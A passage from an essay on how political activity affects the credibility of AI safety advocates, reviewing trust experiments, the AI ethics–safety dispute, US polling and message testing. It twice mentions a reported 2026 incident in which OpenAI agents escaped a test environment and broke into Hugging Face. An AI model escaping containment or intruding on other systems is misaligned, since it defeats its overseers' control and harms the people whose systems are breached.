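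Endorsing a candidate damages credibility much more. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) describes an experiment with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president the year before, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Zhang compared the answers of the 3,885 participants who preferred either Biden or Trump.

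Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature*'s knowledge 0.85 standard deviations lower than other Trump supporters did, and its impartiality 0.63 lower. Biden supporters who read about it rated the journal's knowledge only 0.11 higher than other Biden supporters did, and its impartiality about the same. The gap between the two groups' ratings of its knowledge was 0.39 standard deviations among people who hadn't read about the endorsement and 1.35 among those who had.

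The loss of trust affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles from several sources about how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who hadn't heard about the endorsement asked for the article from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had. Among Biden supporters, 56.4% asked for it without the endorsement, and the endorsement made no clear difference. In a country split evenly between the two groups, the share asking for it would fall from about 47% to about 40%. Zhang also found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

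Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.16 for impartiality. These drops were between a seventh and a quarter as large as the fall in trust in *Nature* itself. Zhang warns that a less famous organisation might not affect others' reputations this way. But AI safety is a small field in which a few donors fund many groups, so a safety super PAC's endorsements could plausibly make Republicans or Democrats less willing to believe a testing organisation that endorsed nobody.

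Surprise made the damage worse. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure *Nature* had made one. Van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier research with a similar finding. Scientists who tried to persuade an audience lost its trust if it had expected plain information, but not if they were open about their motives. An organisation that has always said it backs candidates may therefore lose less trust than a research institute that suddenly starts backing them.

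Zhang surveyed participants only once, so we don't know how long the effect lasts. Zhang also didn't test whether *Nature* would have lost less credibility if it had criticised Trump's handling of the pandemic without endorsing anyone. Many safety groups do roughly this when they attack a president's AI policy.

Another experiment suggests that a scientist can lose trust just by revealing which party she prefers. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate fictional academics whose political posts were based on real tweets. On average, participants found strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible. The penalty was 7% for moderately Democratic scientists and 9% for moderately Republican ones. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic scientists about equally but trusted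 Republican ones less, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican scientists. A second sample of 2,000 people produced much the same results.

Alabrese and colleagues also found that economists could lose credibility with some readers by sharing research on a politically charged topic, even if they showed no party loyalty. This makes it harder to separate policy from party. If mandatory testing of AI models becomes a Democratic cause, a researcher who calls for it may start to lose more credibility, closer to what she would lose by making a political endorsement, even though her position hasn't changed.

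### Colleagues and company staff

A scientist can keep the public's trust and still lose her colleagues' trust. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, treats losing the public's trust and losing colleagues' trust as separate risks, because only other scientists can properly judge whether someone's work is objective. The experiments on the public provide very little evidence about trust among colleagues.

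Scientists may overestimate how much political posts damage their credibility with the public. Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists, who expected more damage than the experiment had found. The scientists also thought it more acceptable to give opinions within their own expertise than outside it. Peers would therefore probably find it more acceptable for a machine-learning researcher to testify about how to test a model than to campaign on immigration.

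Many machine-learning researchers may not need to be convinced that the danger from AI is real. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a 2018 study in which the median machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on human-level AI leading to outcomes such as human extinction. A researcher who accepts that estimate can still think that alignment research is vague or badly done, and only better research will change her mind.

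Company staff have more specific reasons to trust or distrust outsiders. An evaluator who misreports how a model works, or leaks what an engineer told him in confidence, will find it harder to get help next time. He could also lose access by campaigning politically if the company's managers regard him as an opponent. But staff don't always share their managers' politics, as the backlash at OpenAI over its president's super PAC donation showed. That is only one case, and the people who could best describe how companies treat critics often can't speak freely.

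Working closely with a company may also make people outside it trust a researcher less. Van Sebille and colleagues describe experiments in which climate scientists lost much of their credibility when people learned that they used a lot of energy, and support for the policies they recommended also fell. Someone who warns that AI could kill everyone while helping to build it has a similar problem. She may have an excellent reason for working there, but outsiders who hear only her warning and her employer's name won't know it.

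### The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Many AI ethics researchers criticized it for focusing on speculative dangers while companies were already harming people. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe each side's criticisms of the other, though they think the division into two camps is a caricature.

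The ethics critics say that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, and that talk of all-powerful machines is free advertising for the companies building them. They also say this talk takes money and officials' attention away from people who need help now, such as job applicants rejected by biased software. They see the safety community as a closed group of highly educated white men from rich countries, who are unlikely to suffer such harms themselves and so tend to overlook them. Some trace the whole field to an ideology with roots in eugenics. Ethics researchers also have personal grievances, because their careers have suffered when they criticised AI companies, and safety advocates have then dismissed their work as a collection of "pet issues".

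Safety researchers complain that their critics reject the possibility of uncontrollable AI without giving good reasons. Calling a language model "spicy autocorrect" doesn't show what later models will be unable to do. This dismissal has become less convincing since OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Safety researchers also think that dealing only with present harms could be futile if a much larger disaster is coming. They regard the charge about ideology as unfair because it lumps together several movements and doesn't address whether AI is dangerous.

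They are right about that last point, because a belief can have disreputable origins and still be true. The complaint about who belongs to the field is harder to answer. Even clever people are less likely to notice when automated welfare or credit systems go wrong if no such system has ever turned them down.

Bristow and colleagues think much of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety researchers comes from a factual disagreement. Ethics researchers mostly consider the chance of AI escaping human control negligible for the foreseeable future, and safety researchers don't. If the chance really were negligible, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on preventing it would be a scandal. The two sides also tend to differ in values, in that safety researchers often want to help as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are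 worst off now. A single alarming incident might settle the factual disagreement for many people, but it wouldn't settle the difference in values.

Even so, Bristow and colleagues find that both communities think technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously, and that both support many of the same regulations. For example, an ethics scholar and a safety researcher could both want independent audits, one to check for racial bias and the other to check for hidden goals.

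Experiments can partly test the charge that existential risk is a distraction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made this charge, with a headline telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a comparison group read nothing.

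The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, contrary to the critics' claim that existential risk distracts from those harms. The second experiment gave that claim some support. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. But the effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 participants. Whatever people read, they rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

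There is little evidence that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. Ethics critics also complain that the safety movement takes money and officials' time away from such problems, which these experiments don't address. People can worry about both kinds of danger at once, but grants and hearing time spent on extinction can't also be spent on discrimination. To test this second complaint, researchers would have to follow grants and hearings over several years and estimate what would have happened without the safety movement.

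Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, so the two communities also have few chances to change each other's minds. Co-authorship doesn't measure respect, though. A safety researcher may read and cite ethics papers without ever writing one with an ethics scholar, and co-authors may disagree about nearly everything outside their paper.

The AI safety field's culture helps explain why outsiders see it as a closed group. Newcomers to what Ahmed and colleagues describe as an "epistemic community" can easily absorb its beliefs along with its methods. The field's makeup also differs from the public's. Very few members seem to be conservative. Women are scarce, particularly in technical jobs, according to Transformer, although a 2025 survey found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

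Bristow and colleagues use the term "surprising validators" for people who make one group understandable to another because nobody expected them to agree with it. A respected scholar of algorithmic bias who takes loss of control seriously could do more for AI safety's credibility in AI ethics than another letter from people who have always worried about it. A conservative engineer might persuade Republicans who would ignore a typical member of the AI safety community. But such people are convincing only while they are free to disagree, so a safety group that hires one as a spokesperson may lose most of the benefit.

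### What Americans think about AI

American voters divide by party over AI much less than their representatives do. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found in July that about 85% of each party's supporters considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes another survey in which majorities of both parties believed AI would threaten the future of humanity, and 58% of Americans agreed that the government should strictly regulate it. Jobs are more divisive. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March, asked people with jobs whether they worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

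| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 87% | 84% | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 86% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | 60% | – | 53% | Cobb County Courier |
| Somewhat or very worried about losing work to AI | 50% | 41% | 32% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

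The first two rows show almost no difference between the parties. The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 points for its whole sample. The margin for each party must be larger, so the five-point gap on the off switch could be chance, but the 18-point gap on jobs almost certainly isn't. An advocate who leads with jobs may therefore get more attention from Democrats than from Republicans.

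The size of a majority depends heavily on the question. Respondents to the off-switch question had to agree or disagree with a statement, a format that tends to produce agreement, and a safeguard with no stated drawback is easy to agree with. When the institute made people choose between two approaches, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. A campaigner could honestly cite the same poll to say that most voters reject a ban or that most want one, because a ban on more powerful AI got only 21% when the alternative was oversight, while an outright ban got 63% when the alternative was no regulation.

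Voters can also want a rule without trusting the people who would enforce it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (February 2026) reported that Democrats had come to doubt the US government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans did. The obvious explanation is that Trump was running the government. If so, Democrats' trust in a federal AI regulator will depend on who is president, and advocates who want a lasting institution need to design one that people will accept when the other party appoints its director.

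None of these answers shows whom people believe about AI. Research on climate scientists suggests that motives will matter a lot. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 survey in which only 23% of American adults thought concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time. The public might trust AI safety researchers more, since fewer people have heard of them, or less, since many have worked for the companies they warn about.

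### Which warnings move people

Existential risk does badly as a campaign message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about several AI dangers on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children showed the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how extinction relates to their own lives.

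A longer explanation can work better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a book talk at Harvard followed by a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if advanced AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. People who had known least about the subject changed their minds most. The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried, so most voters would probably react less strongly. The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk.

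Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers a way to combine the two kinds of warning. In July and August, the firm ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to react to messages as they heard them. One story worked with all four groups. It began with problems people already recognise, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then presented the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of what was coming, and finally discussed catastrophe.

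This fits the earlier test, in which the existential risk message failed when used on its own. But focus groups are small, and participants who like a message among people with similar politics may not remember it a week later, after hearing the other side.

The order of the story could also damage trust. If an organiser worries mainly about extinction but talks mainly about jobs, opponents can expose the difference. The earlier finding about openness suggests that she could reduce this risk by saying early on that she cares about both and which one worries her more. That may make the message a little less effective when she delivers it, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

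Persuading people is easier than getting them to act. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

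Participants could then choose a petition to support. About 43% said they would sign one, but only around 3% went to the website and signed. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered the share willing to sign by about three percentage points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI shifts opinions but reduces mobilisation, and suggest this may be why parties had said so little about AI.

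American politicians have since said a lot about AI, so that part of the explanation is out of date for the United States. The experiment was also about jobs and growth, not loss of control. But the gap between 43% and 3% is a reason for caution about every poll in which large majorities support AI safety. A senator who reads that 86% of voters want an off switch doesn't know how many would write to her about it, let alone vote against her over it.

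### How little is known about officials

Officials' trust matters most for passing a law, but none of these experiments studied officials. The evidence about them is mostly gossip, though some of it is revealing. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who said that people in Silicon Valley place effective altruists "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". If that is even roughly right, moving left or right to please one group would confirm the other's suspicions.

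Alabrese and colleagues ran the closest thing to an experiment on political insiders, testing 135 journalists. They rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to put their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The penalties for Democratic scientists were 5% and 2%, too small to distinguish from zero, probably because many of the journalists were liberals. Professional experience evidently didn't stop the journalists from judging scientists by party, but congressional staff might behave differently because they deal with the same advisers for years and can check whether past advice was good.

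Officials also have more at stake than a member of the public reading about *Nature*, because an endorsement of their opponent could put them out of a job. If a safety group's allies had spent money against a Republican staffer's boss, she might therefore react to the group far more strongly than Zhang's Trump supporters reacted to *Nature*. Or she might react less strongly, because she regards campaign spending as ordinary business and needs someone who can explain the bill on short notice.

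Researchers could test how political activity affects a safety group's credibility by asking congressional staff from both parties to rate the same technical briefing on AI testing, varying only what they are told about the organisation behind it. Some would be told that it has never taken a position on a bill, others that it has campaigned for a testing law, and others that its donors also fund a super PAC that opposes their party. Congressional staff are busy and hard to recruit, so the sample would be small. But safety groups would learn more about how much their election spending hurts their credibility with staff from even a hundred honest answers than from another survey of several thousand voters.
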